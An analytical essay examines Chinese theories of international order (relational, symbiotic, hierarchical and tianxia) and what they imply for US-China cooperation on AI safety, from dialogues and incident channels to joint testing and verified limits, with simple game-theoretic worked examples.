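# Chinese ideas of international order and the prospects for joint AI safety cooperation

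## The parties, the agreements in view and the basic terms

International order means the settled patterns, rules and institutions through which states deal with one another. Chinese ideas of international order are accounts by scholars and officials in China of what holds the world of states together and what should. Some Chinese scholars base this order on lasting relationships, some on the moral standing of the leading state, and some on coexistence in a single world that has no outsiders. The Chinese government mainly invokes the more familiar principle that sovereign states are legally equal.

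These ideas bear on artificial intelligence because the United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. According to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%. An agreement on frontier AI that left out either country would not achieve much.

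In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) name two dangers that Chinese models could pose to the rest of the world: help with developing dangerous pathogens, and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. American models could pose the same dangers to China. A government that regulates its own developers well is still exposed to models released by the other country's developers, so each government has a reason to want some say over the other's conduct.

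The American and Chinese governments may mean different things by an agreement. An American negotiator with a background in nuclear arms control is likely to picture a text with numerical limits and inspectors to check them. A Chinese counterpart might picture a continuing relationship of which the text is only one part, or a pledge between sovereign states that neither has the right to police. They could then sign the same text and expect different things from it. Whether Chinese officials think this way is an open and difficult question.

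### Four levels of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI safety" covers arrangements that ask very different things of the parties. It helps to separate four levels.

1. Exchanging views. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
2. Warning of incidents. Days later the two governments agreed to set up a communication line for AI-related incidents, the subject of ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
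3. Testing models jointly or in parallel. In July 2026 British and American government institutes together assessed the hacking ability of a Chinese model and published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
4. Accepting verified limits. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch the destruction.

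Level one requires little beyond officials' time, yet some in Washington oppose even this. When the Trump administration announced plans for AI talks in May 2026, Semafor found senators divided, but not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, wanted the talks to lead to some kind of international agreement. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected intellectual property theft.

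Level two is what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, a step such as a hotline or notification that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The parties still have to decide what counts as an incident, and a government that uses the hotline may have to admit a failure to its main rival.

At level three, the obstacle is access to the models. Joint testing lets outsiders examine a model. Parallel testing exposes less, because each side tests its own models by a shared method and then compares results. Access is currently unequal, because the leading Chinese developers tend to release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, while the strongest American models are closed. American testers can download Kimi K3, but Chinese testers cannot download Claude, and Semafor noted that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had refused a Chinese think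 tank access to another model, Mythos. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two allied governments can run a joint test, but it doesn't show whether rivals can.

Level four is an arms-control-style agreement, in which rivals accept specified limits and check each other's compliance. Verification, the collection and assessment of evidence that a party is keeping an agreement, is central at this level. The United States and China have no such agreement for AI. States do not have to go through the levels in order. Two states could compare test results without first setting up a hotline, though it is hard to see them reaching level four with no practice at the others.

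Diplomatic tracks are defined by who takes part. Track one is official talks between governments, track two is unofficial talks among experts, and track 1.5 mixes officials and experts. Only track one can produce a commitment. The other two are useful because participants can try out proposals that no government has to endorse, but for the same reason their results are easy to overrate.

### Who speaks for China

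China's constitution gives the State Council, the cabinet, the power to conclude treaties, and the standing committee of the legislature the power to ratify important ones. In practice the leadership of the Communist Party decides. Only that leadership can commit the state to a limit on its own AI developers, so level four requires its approval. A proposal that starts at the top can also advance quickly. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, President Xi Jinping then took it up, and within about a year 29 countries had signed its founding agreement.

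The foreign ministry puts the leaders' decisions into words. Its account of the September 2026 summit was one page long, and the Associated Press report carried by ABC News called it light on details. The ministry can exchange views and negotiate the text of a warning arrangement. It does not regulate laboratories, so other parts of the state must support any promise about how a Chinese developer will behave. It is also not the only ministry involved in AI talks, since the September exchange on AI took place within trade consultations.

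Authority over developers lies with the technical regulators. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry, and the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services, including public chatbots. Both are increasingly involved in diplomacy. Tanner and colleagues list the industry ministry among the organizers of Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration as host of a regional forum on AI the same month. At a UN summit in Geneva that month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, called on organizations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. This is a non-binding level-three proposal from people who could do the work.

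State-linked scholars are the Chinese voices that foreigners in AI safety hear most often, and their standing is the hardest to judge. Many belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose Chinese name puts development before safety. Its founders launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

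The association's leaders say it has government support. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, find that claim credible but the exact relationship unclear. As of mid-2025 the association's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Academics in China often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, so a foreign expert who talks to Fu Ying or Xue Lan may be talking to someone the leadership will later hear from. Such conversations are far from a commitment. They also blur the line between track two and track 1.5, because a Chinese participant with no official post may have better access to the leadership than many officials do.

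Companies can commit only themselves. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, says that it measured and deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account unusually frank for a product launch. Moonshot's decision does not bind other Chinese developers. Company heads do sometimes meet China's leaders. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng met both Li Qiang and Xi Jinping in early 2025, around the time his company's R1 model shook financial markets. Such access gives a company influence over policy, but it does not let the company make promises for the state.

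### The position in late 2026

The United States and China have reached level one and have agreed in principle on level two. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, but it produced the plan for an incident channel and for a dialogue on AI in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an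 alert. The parties are technically close, with the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best American models available to the public on 3 December.

That figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that puts models of different dates on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first public closed model to score as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which reached that level 93 days earlier. Its successor, Fable 5.2, leads the index with 368. The comparison leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so the gap between the laboratories may well be greater.

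Tests of hacking ability give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute compared two slightly older Chinese models with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

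Estimates of the gap depend on who is measuring and what they measure, as they do for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of those two models. DeepSeek's own paper conceded a lag of about 3 to 6 months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The American government's own assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), put it at about 8 months. The trend is also somewhat uncertain. The British figures suggest that the gap is narrowing, at least in hacking, but CFR thought the overall gap might be widening, because American firms were using AI to speed up the development of their next models.

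For anyone designing an agreement, the important question is probably how the gap between Chinese and American models would change if American companies slowed down, not how many months it is today. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that today's gap does not settle this question. It splits Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. China's progress would also slow if much of it derives from American models, but China would catch up if most of it is homegrown.

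A cap on computing power at present levels would leave China with about a fifth as much as the United States, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse it whatever its ideas about international order.

### Inferring policy from theory

That last point is an instance of a general problem, which is that several explanations can fit the same decision. Suppose Beijing turned down foreign inspection of its data centers. A scholar who emphasizes relationships could explain that China values trust built over time more than formal rules. A diplomat could cite sovereignty. A skeptic could answer that the side with fewer chips does not want its rival to know how many it has. The refusal would fit all three explanations equally well, so it would not be evidence for one over the others.

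A theory of international order can relate to a policy in three ways. It may have shaped the policy, so that officials with other ideas would have chosen differently. Officials may have used it to justify a choice they made for other reasons. Or it may have had no effect, and any resemblance between the theory and the policy is a coincidence.

These possibilities leave somewhat different evidence. If a theory shaped a decision, the decision-makers should have known its ideas before they decided, and the theory should help to predict something that self-interest does not. The best evidence would be a case in which the theory and the government's interest favored opposite choices and the government followed the theory. If the theory only justified the decision, its vocabulary should appear late, mostly in speeches, and officials should stretch it to cover a change of course. Internal Chinese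 deliberations are mostly closed to outsiders, so the evidence about timing will often be thin. The government can also influence the theory, since scholars at state universities have reasons to develop theories that suit it.

CnAISDA is a useful case because its history is unusually well documented, though the idea involved was AI safety and not a theory of world order. Singer and colleagues trace it from a small group of worried Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, through the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, to a body with state support in 2025. They see signs in a speech by Xi that the group may be influencing the leadership, but they think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. If so, the scholars' ideas shaped the institution but were not the main reason it won support. The same could be true of theories of order,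 in which case asking whether a theory caused a policy would be too blunt.

A theory that played no part in a government's decision could still affect later ones if the government uses it afterwards to justify what it did. Once a government has publicly defended its conduct by appeal to a principle, other states and its own officials can quote that principle back at it. How much this constrains a great power is debatable.

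## Relational order: obligations that grow from continuing relationships

Qin Yaqing, long a professor at the Beijing university that trains many of China's diplomats, China Foreign Affairs University, gives the fullest account of the idea that a signed text is only one part of a continuing relationship. Relational order is his idea that order consists in continually managing relationships and does not rest on rules alone. He published his theory in Chinese in 2012 and rewrote it in English as *A Relational Theory of World Politics* (2018). He knows the theories he argues against, and translated a leading American one, Alexander Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics*, into Chinese.

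### Actors made by their relationships

The main Western theories of international relations disagree about whether power, institutions or ideas matter most, but Qin thinks they all assume that the world consists of separate actors, each with its own properties and interests, who then meet and deal with one another. Qin begins instead with their relations. He holds that a state exists alongside others from the start, gets its identity from its relations with them, and cannot work out its interests in isolation. But he thinks putting collective interest before everything is as much a mistake as putting self-interest first.

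One consequence is what Qin calls the logic of relationality. An actor has to know its relationship to the other party before it can judge which actions are rational. A trader who treated family members like customers would be acting irrationally. In world politics, Qin borrows Wendt's example of American nuclear policy, which treats Britain very differently from North Korea. Qin denies that this is double dealing, since every state does the same.

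A simpler explanation is that Britain is an ally and North Korea is not. Qin makes the stronger claim that a long relationship changes what each side sees as its interests. The two explanations are hard to tell apart while an alliance is working well.

Qin thinks about relationships using zhongyong dialectics, named after the Confucian doctrine of the mean. It treats the world as pairs of opposites modeled on yin and yang. Each pole contains something of the other and makes up for its weaknesses. Qin takes harmony between them as basic and conflict, though real, as a deviation. Hegel's dialectics also works with opposites, but Qin reads it as taking conflict as basic, to be overcome when something new replaces both. Someone using zhongyong looks for what is reasonable in each of two opposed claims, rather than using formal logic to decide which is true. A negotiator who thought this way could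 treat the United States as both a rival over chips and a partner against loss of control.

Qin explicitly postulates that relations are fundamentally harmonious. Basing an AI agreement on that assumption would be rash, but much of what he says about how states manage relationships does not depend on it.

### Order as something states keep doing

Qin describes governance as a process of negotiating arrangements that manage relationships, so that the members of a community cooperate and come to trust one another. On this view, governance manages the relations among actors rather than each actor separately. The process has no final state. *Reconceptualizing International Order* (Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller 2024), a review of four Chinese theories, points out that Qin, unlike the others, gives no clear picture of a finished order. A round of talks that ends without an agreement may still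 have produced some order if the parties understand each other better afterwards.

Relational order depends heavily on trust. Many scholars of international relations treat trust as a calculation, in which one state trusts another when it believes the other would rather cooperate than take advantage. Qin's idea of trust is closer to the trust between friends. It comes from how the parties have behaved, and it can make some options unthinkable. Members of a security community, for example, believe that force is no way to settle a dispute. An arms inspector's findings can inform a state's calculation about whether to trust another. For Qin, letting the inspector in would also be an act within the relationship, and it could build more trust than the findings alone.

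He calls rules extremely important and suggests that combining rule-based and relational governance may work better than either alone. He draws partly on business scholars' studies of how firms rely on relationships as well as contracts. Xiong and colleagues object that he does not explain how to combine the two kinds of governance. He also suggests that culture decides which kind a state prefers. If so, the likely result is competing orders rather than a synthesis.

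For AI, at least, written agreements and long relationships could play different roles. An agreement can list the events that a laboratory must report, but it can't anticipate every ambiguous one. When a model does something the drafters didn't foresee, officials on both sides have to judge how significant it is, and they will probably do this better if they have dealt with each other for years.

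### Symbiosis, and rules kept as gifts

Ren Xiao, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, is the advocate of symbiosis theory best known abroad. The theory starts from the differences between states. In *A Chinese Theory of International Relations, on China's Own Terms*, a translation of an October 2025 article, Ren writes that it first recognizes the interests of individual states and then looks for ways they can live together. He criticizes the belief that states must be alike to cooperate well, which he sees in the American-led order and its preference for democracies. He thinks states can gain from their differences, as the sections of an orchestra do. An AI agreement based on this theory would not require either country to change its political system. But respect for difference also favors non-interference, which makes it harder to defend inspections inside another country's laboratories.

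Ren's article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, describes four theories, so its publication there should not be read as official approval of his own. The article also calls on scholars to turn Xi Jinping's diplomatic thought into academic concepts, and in this respect the party influences the scholars rather than the other way round. The scholars also differ among themselves. The introduction to *Debating the Chinese School(s) of IR Theory* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which Ren co-wrote, warns that a single label could stifle the variety of Chinese work.

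Shih Chih-yu, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, is the least sentimental of the three. *Re-Worlding China*, his essay for E-International Relations, summarizes his theory, the balance of relationships. Shih distinguishes prior relations between states from improvised ones. In a prior relation, states already share some principle, such as a belief in human rights or in the rules of a regime, and each follows the rules as part of its identity. In an improvised relation, they share no such principle, so they avoid becoming strangers through rituals and through gifts such as a tariff waiver, a favorable vote or help in arranging a truce. When the relationship is in trouble, a wise state offers a concession and waits for the other side to confirm that the relationship still holds. If it can't be repaired, the states re-establish it on new terms, sometimes after a period of open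 rivalry or economic decoupling.

Shih's most useful idea for AI governance is that a state can follow a rule as a gift to other states. In the World Health Organization, for instance, a state that believes in the regime follows its rules out of solidarity, while a state in an improvised relation may follow the same rules to please the other members, and may stop when some other relationship needs attention. Shih says these motives are hard to tell apart from outside. For example, China may have agreed to press North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons because it accepted the norm against proliferation, or because it was acting as a friend to Washington. Similarly, an inspector could verify that China was keeping a limit on AI training and still not know whether it would keep the limit after a quarrel over something else.

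### How these ideas differ from familiar Western ones

Much of this sounds like liberal interdependence, the theory that states which trade and share institutions cooperate because they would lose too much by breaking those ties. But Qin thinks ties also change what states want, while the liberal theory says they change only what states stand to lose from conflict. Ren is closer to the liberals, and Xiong and colleagues note how much symbiosis resembles the economic argument that countries gain by specializing. Unlike the liberals, though, Ren denies that reliable cooperation needs liberal or democratic partners. Shih hardly relies on mutual profit, since a gift may require a sacrifice from the giver and bring no specific return.

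The comparison with repeated games is harder. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better still by betraying the other. Both betray if they play only once, but cooperation can be the better choice if they expect to keep meeting, because a player who betrays now can expect punishment later. Qin accepts this result but interprets it differently. After the first round the players are no longer strangers, and he thinks they cooperate partly because of this relatedness.

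The two readings usually predict the same behavior, but they differ when the players know that a round is the last. Self-interested players then have no future cooperation to protect and should betray, while players whose relationship has changed what they want might not. This matters for frontier AI because a government might come to believe that whoever wins the next round will not have to worry about later ones.

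### Zhao's test, with numbers

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, best known for reviving tianxia as the idea of a world authority with no outsiders, gives a more exact account of what related parties owe each other. Under his principle of relational rationality, actors should first minimize mutual harm and only then seek their own gain. He counts a change as a "Confucian improvement" only if every party gains. As Xiong and colleagues put it, Zhao treats gains as inseparable, so either all gain or none does.

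Economists more often use Pareto improvement, in which nobody loses and somebody gains. A change that moves two states from payoffs (a, b) to (a′, b′) is a Pareto improvement if a′ ≥ a and b′ ≥ b, with at least one strictly greater. It is a Confucian improvement only if a′ > a and b′ > b. Economists know this stricter condition too, but Zhao adds the claim that a change is unacceptable if one party gains while the other's position stays the same.

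The payoffs below are invented. State A has a lead in AI, and unrestrained racing is the starting point.

| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Pareto improvement on racing? | Confucian improvement on racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained racing | (1, 1) | – | – |
| Freeze that locks in A's lead | (5, 1) | Yes | No |
| Freeze with compensation for B | (4, 2) | Yes | Yes |

The plain freeze makes A much safer and richer and does nothing for B. An economist could recommend it because B loses nothing, but B has no reason to sign. In the compensated freeze, A gives up one unit, perhaps as access to chips, and B gains too.

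The test does not determine how to divide the gains, so (4.9, 1.1) would pass. It also leaves out relative position. B goes from level with A to two units behind, and a government that fears its rival may mind that more than it values the extra unit. Finally, the result depends on the starting point. If A could make racing worse for B, so that the payoffs from racing were (1, 0.5), the plain freeze would pass after all.

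A deal that passes the test can still be broken. Suppose a state gets 6 if it secretly breaks the compensated freeze while the other keeps it. Complying gives A only 4 and B only 2, so in a single round both have a reason to cheat.

Repeated dealings can help sustain a deal. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, and suppose that a broken deal leads to racing forever after. For A, keeping the deal is worth 4/(1 − d) and breaking it is worth 6 + d/(1 − d), so keeping it is at least as good when d is 0.4 or more. For B, which gets only 2 a year from the deal, d must be at least 0.8. An even split of (3, 3) would put both thresholds at 0.6. A fairer division therefore makes the deal safer, because the party that gains less from it is most likely to break it. These thresholds assume that the other side detects cheating within a year.

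We can add relatedness to the same calculation by having each state count the other's payoff at a weight w, with the victim of a broken deal getting 0. In a single round, A compares 4 + 2w with 6, and B compares 2 + 4w with 6. Both need w to be at least 1, which means caring about a rival as much as about oneself. Some families may care that much, but the United States and China will not. A smaller weight still helps when the game repeats. At w = 0.2, B's threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. Qin might well object that this approach starts with separate payoffs and adds concern for others afterwards. But it suggests that goodwill between rivals could support an agreement without coming close to replacing verification.

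### Three predictions for AI cooperation

None of the works described here discusses AI. But if Chinese officials do think in relational terms, three things should follow.

If Chinese officials see order as a process, they should value talks even before the talks produce anything. A regular meeting would already be part of that order, and canceling one would do damage even when no agreement was near. American officials who ask what a dialogue has delivered would then be applying a standard that their Chinese counterparts don't share. An alternative explanation is that China values talks because it is behind in AI, and talks bring it information and status without requiring it to accept limits. Better evidence for the relational explanation would be a dialogue that China continued when doing so went against its other interests, or after Chinese models had caught up with American ones.

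Qin argues that parties cannot know which action is rational, or which norm applies, until they know what they are to each other. If so, a Chinese delegation would want to agree on broad principles, such as a statement about the relationship or the shared purpose of AI, before discussing detailed terms such as thresholds for a training run. But a government that wanted to avoid limits would also start with principles, because they commit it to little. The sequence is not peculiar to China either, since the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 mostly Western and Soviet-bloc states signed, opened with ten general principles. Starting with principles would support Qin's account only if China insisted on it even when the detailed terms on offer favored China.

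If the parties are managing their whole relationship, quarrels elsewhere in it are likely to disrupt technical talks, including those on AI. In Shih's account, rules are gifts, and a party that feels wronged on another matter stops giving. China's suspension of nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024, over arms sales to Taiwan, fits this well, but so does President Carter's request that the Senate delay ratifying an arms treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Linking issues is an old bargaining tactic, so the relational explanation becomes more convincing only if China breaks off talks that clearly serve its own interests.

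The last of these three predictions has the most serious consequences for the incident channel agreed in September 2026. A warning line is most useful during a crisis, which is also when an aggrieved government would be most inclined to stop using it.

### ASEAN, and rivals who start without trust

Qin's example is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967. It has few binding rules, and its members meet often and prefer consultation to votes. Two founders, Indonesia and Malaysia, had been in armed confrontation until 1966. ASEAN has achieved little in enforceable commitments, but Qin would judge it by the habits its members have formed in dealing with one another and by the long peace among its founders.

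Those habits also have other explanations. The political scientist Richard Stubbs traces ASEAN's informal, non-confrontational style partly to Asian cultures, but also to colonial rule and the Cold War, which left its governments protective of their sovereignty and opposed to interference. Governments that want to keep their autonomy have good reason to prefer a body that can't compel them. A Carnegie Endowment assessment (2011) of East Asia's regional organizations, including the wider security forum that ASEAN set up, found that a lack of deep trust among governments was reinforcing their preference for autonomy. We would not expect that finding if years of meetings produced trust.

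ASEAN's dealings with China are a good test of whether broad principles lead to detailed terms. In 2002 the two sides signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea, which called for self-restraint and a later binding code. China then built artificial islands with military airstrips in the disputed waters. In 2023 the two sides were still negotiating the code, and adopted guidelines to speed up the talks. The talks survived the island-building, but they restrained China, the stronger party, very little. The two sides in an AI dialogue could likewise keep meeting every year without limiting what either of them trains.

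Close relations can fail even among members. The ruling families of Thailand and Cambodia had been friends for decades when a border dispute escalated in 2025. Thailand's prime minister phoned Cambodia's former leader Hun Sen and addressed him as "uncle". A recording of the call leaked, the friendship collapsed, and in July the two countries fought for five days.

Qin's main hypothesis about cooperation is that the more closely related actors are, the more likely they are to cooperate. His examples are families and close allies, and Washington and Beijing are much further apart than either. Rivals can learn little from the hypothesis except that they should become closer. Qin also describes a "relator's dilemma", in which cooperating with one partner means letting down another. The United States could face one if an AI agreement with China required it to withhold something from Japan.

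Shih's theory is more useful here because it covers parties who start as strangers. The relationship begins with ritual and a concession, and neither party needs to trust the other at first. The opening between the United States and China in the early 1970s looked rather like this. A visit by American table tennis players came first, and the joint communiqué of 1972 set out the two governments' disagreements side by side. Full diplomatic relations took another seven years. But the two countries also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which had fought China on their border in 1969. No state is a common enemy of this kind in AI, though loss of control might fill that role if both governments came to fear it enough.

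The size of the first gift matters between rivals. In the worked example, a state that freezes alone gets nothing while the other gets 6, so neither state should open with a freeze. Sharing the results of one safety test would be a more sensible start, because the giver loses little if the other state doesn't reciprocate.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics can fairly complain that relational theory is compatible with anything. It can explain a Chinese concession as cultivating the relationship and a walkout as responding to a breach. Shih's category of reconstitution is wide enough to include war. The theory also treats harmony as the basic state and conflict as a deviation from it, so no amount of conflict would show that harmony wasn't basic.

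A thesis from Taiwan shows the difficulty. Ergül (2024), in *From Ancient China to Modern International Relations*, applied Qin's and Shih's theories to China's conduct in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, ASEAN, BRICS, the Belt and Road Initiative and its forum with Central and Eastern Europe, and concluded that they could explain its policies. These undertakings are very different. China helped found the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security body, but does not belong to ASEAN. The European forum has since lost three members, beginning with Lithuania in 2021. When Lithuania then let Taiwan open an office under its own name, China downgraded diplomatic relations and Lithuanian goods stopped clearing Chinese customs. A relational theorist could explain this response, but could also have explained a patient one.

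One reply is that relationality was meant as a starting point for research, not a hypothesis. Rationality is no different, since one can describe almost any action as maximizing something. This is a good answer to anyone who holds Qin to a higher standard than his Western rivals. But it also means that we can't predict what China will do in AI talks from relationality alone.

Qin (2024) responds to a related criticism that his theory contains tensions, such as the one between structure and process. He argues that these tensions may well disappear for a reader who adopts the zhongyong view and stops dividing things into opposed pairs. This may make the theory consistent, but it also makes it harder to test, because it is hard to name any outcome that a theory would rule out if it accepts both sides of each pair.

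His best defense is the hypothesis that closer relations bring more cooperation, because evidence could show it to be false. To test it, a researcher would have to measure closeness separately from cooperation, perhaps by the age of a dialogue or the number of officials who have worked together before. Even then, states that expect to cooperate will hold more meetings, so the expected cooperation may explain the closeness. The three predictions about AI talks can also be tested, provided someone writes down in advance which Chinese decisions would count against them.

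## Hierarchical order: rank, authority and the duties of the strongest state

Most relationships between states are unequal, and the relational theorists say fairly little about what the stronger side owes the weaker. Two other Chinese scholars focus on this question. Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University, wants a leading state that obeys its own rules before it asks others to. Zhao Tingyang, the philosopher whose test for a fair bargain requires every party to gain, wants an authority above all states. Neither idea is government policy, and Chinese officials say states are equals.

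### Three meanings of hierarchy

Hierarchy can mean unequal power, such as the large American lead over China in computing, but having the most power does not give a state the right to lead.

The word can also mean accepted authority, where weaker states follow a leader because they think it has the right to lead. Authority and power often don't go together. Pope John Paul II had no army, but Argentina and Chile let him mediate their border dispute after they nearly went to war in 1978. Germany had overwhelming power over Denmark in 1940 but no authority there.

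States can have unequal duties because of their rank. In an essay on Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BC, Yan gives the example of farm tariffs. China agreed to cut its own before the ASEAN countries cut theirs, while Japan wanted equal terms. Yan thinks this difference is why China's economic cooperation with ASEAN advanced faster than Japan's. But rank can also bring privileges, and powerful states tend to confuse these with their duties. Jora (2026) points out in *Paradigms of the Emerging Chinese International Relations Theory* that European colonial powers also described their rule as the strong helping the weak.

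People discussing AI policy can easily confuse a strong state's duties with its authority. Even if the country with the most advanced models should accept the strictest limits, it doesn't follow that it may set limits for anyone else.

### Yan Xuetong: the leader obeys first

Realists in international relations hold that states look after themselves because no government stands above them. Yan accepts this but adds, in his theory of "moral realism", that a powerful state gains followers, and so more influence, by behaving morally. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, Yan (2019) sorts leading states into four types, based on whether others can trust their promises and whether they act on one consistent principle.

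| | Others trust its promises | Others do not trust its promises |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent principle | Humane authority (Western Zhou dynasty; the United States under Franklin Roosevelt) | Tyranny (Qin dynasty; Nazi Germany) |
| Double standard | Hegemony (both superpowers in the Cold War) | Anemocracy (King You of Zhou) |

A hegemon keeps its promises to allies and is ruthless toward rivals. A tyranny is consistent only in its ruthlessness. An "anemocracy", literally rule by the wind, bullies weak states and gives way to strong ones. According to legend, King You lit the warning beacons to amuse a concubine, so his allies ignored them when invaders really came.

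Humane authority (*wangdao*) is Yan's term for leadership that earns its standing by first obeying the norms it promotes. Such a state sets an example, rewards states that follow the norms and punishes those that break them. Larson (2020), in *Can China Change the International System?*, stresses that the leading state must follow the norms toward rivals as well as friends. Xiong and colleagues observe that in Yan's theory the rules apply above all to the dominant state. In most theories of hegemony, the leader sets rules for others.

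The reasoning behind this is practical. No one can force the strongest state to obey a rule, so its obedience is good evidence that the rule doesn't exist only to keep others down. Weaker states then have a reason to follow its example, and will resent it less when it punishes a violator. If the strongest state exempts itself, they learn to obey rules only while they are too weak to break them. Yan thinks rivalry strengthens the incentive to obey, because two powers competing for followers both want to look trustworthy.

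But this makes morality a means to influence. A state that restrained itself to win followers would have little reason to continue once it no longer needed them, and a government that expected AI to give it decisive power might think it had reached that point. Yan also assumes that states already agree on basic moral norms, but they have not agreed, for instance, on how much testing an AI model needs before release. A leading state would have to invent the rule it claimed to follow, and rivals would suspect it of choosing one that suited its own companies.

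Yan's modern example is weak too. He counts Roosevelt's administration as humane because it liberated occupied countries and helped to create the United Nations. But he also requires a humane authority to live by the same values at home and abroad, and Roosevelt's government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry. He applies this requirement more strictly to China, which he thinks is unlikely to become a humane authority in the foreseeable future, partly because its government pursues different values at home and abroad. He has more hope for a younger generation of leaders. His theory is therefore hard to read as propaganda for the present government.

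### Zhao Tingyang: a world with no outside

Tianxia literally means "all under heaven", and Zhao's central principle is *wuwai*, "no outside". In a world of separate states, each can leave foreigners to bear the harm its decisions cause, as a country does when it lets a company release a model that criminals abroad will use. Once every country belongs to the same system, Zhao argues, there are no foreigners left to bear that harm. He does not expect the members to share a religion or an ideology.

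Zhao's historical model is the Western Zhou dynasty, which ruled part of northern China from about 1046 to 771 BC. After overthrowing the Shang, the Zhou had to govern a large territory with many different peoples. They kept a royal domain at the center and let lords govern their own states around it. Zhao compares the result to a whirlpool. As Xiong and colleagues explain, members gained more inside the system than they could alone and came to depend on one another, and because the system excluded no one, outsiders preferred joining it to destroying it. A modern version might attract states by offering computing power and access to advanced models.

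By this standard the United Nations is too weak. Zhao sees it as a possible forerunner of a tianxia institution, but one with little power or independence. It also rests on sovereignty, which lets each member put its own interests first. The same objection applies to WAICO, whose members are also sovereign states.

*Berlin debates* (Zhao, Feger and colleagues) records a 2019 discussion in which Zhao sketched a constitution for such a world. The public has one vote, which it uses to choose what it wants. A committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars have one vote each and can veto choices they think unworkable. Zhao adapted this from an ancient Chinese scheme in which the king, the ministers, the people and two forms of divination had one vote each. If one divination was unfavorable, the king could still act at home but should not take risks abroad. A modern version of that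 rule would let scientists stop an AI project whose dangers might cross borders.

Luise Müller, a law professor in Dresden, asked whether Zhao's system would need a central power to punish those who refused to cooperate. Zhao replied that altruism was too rare to rely on. He also distrusted political authority, because it could become a dictatorship, and democracy, because a selfish majority is dangerous too. He admitted that he had no practical strategy, so his system includes a world authority but doesn't explain how it would enforce anything.

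### Did rank keep the peace?

Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, objected in the same discussion that the Western Zhou lasted only 275 years and left too few records for anyone to reconstruct it. Zhao answered that its political model survived for about 800 years, and that his theory does not depend on the history. But if it doesn't, he can't use the Zhou as evidence that a tianxia order would work.

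Historians know much more about the tributary system of the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1912). Rulers in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere sent envoys with gifts to the Chinese emperor, acknowledged his higher rank, and received titles, gifts and trade in return. Zhao denies that this was tianxia, which he thinks ended when the Qin unified China in 221 BC. Ren Xiao, however, treats the premodern East Asian order as a model for his symbiosis theory.

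The American political scientist David Kang, in *East Asia Before the West* (2010), argues that the system was a stable hierarchy. He counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. In his account, the neighbors shared China's Confucian culture and saw its rank as legitimate, and China largely left them to govern themselves. China's relations with the nomads of the steppe, who did not share that culture, were far more violent.

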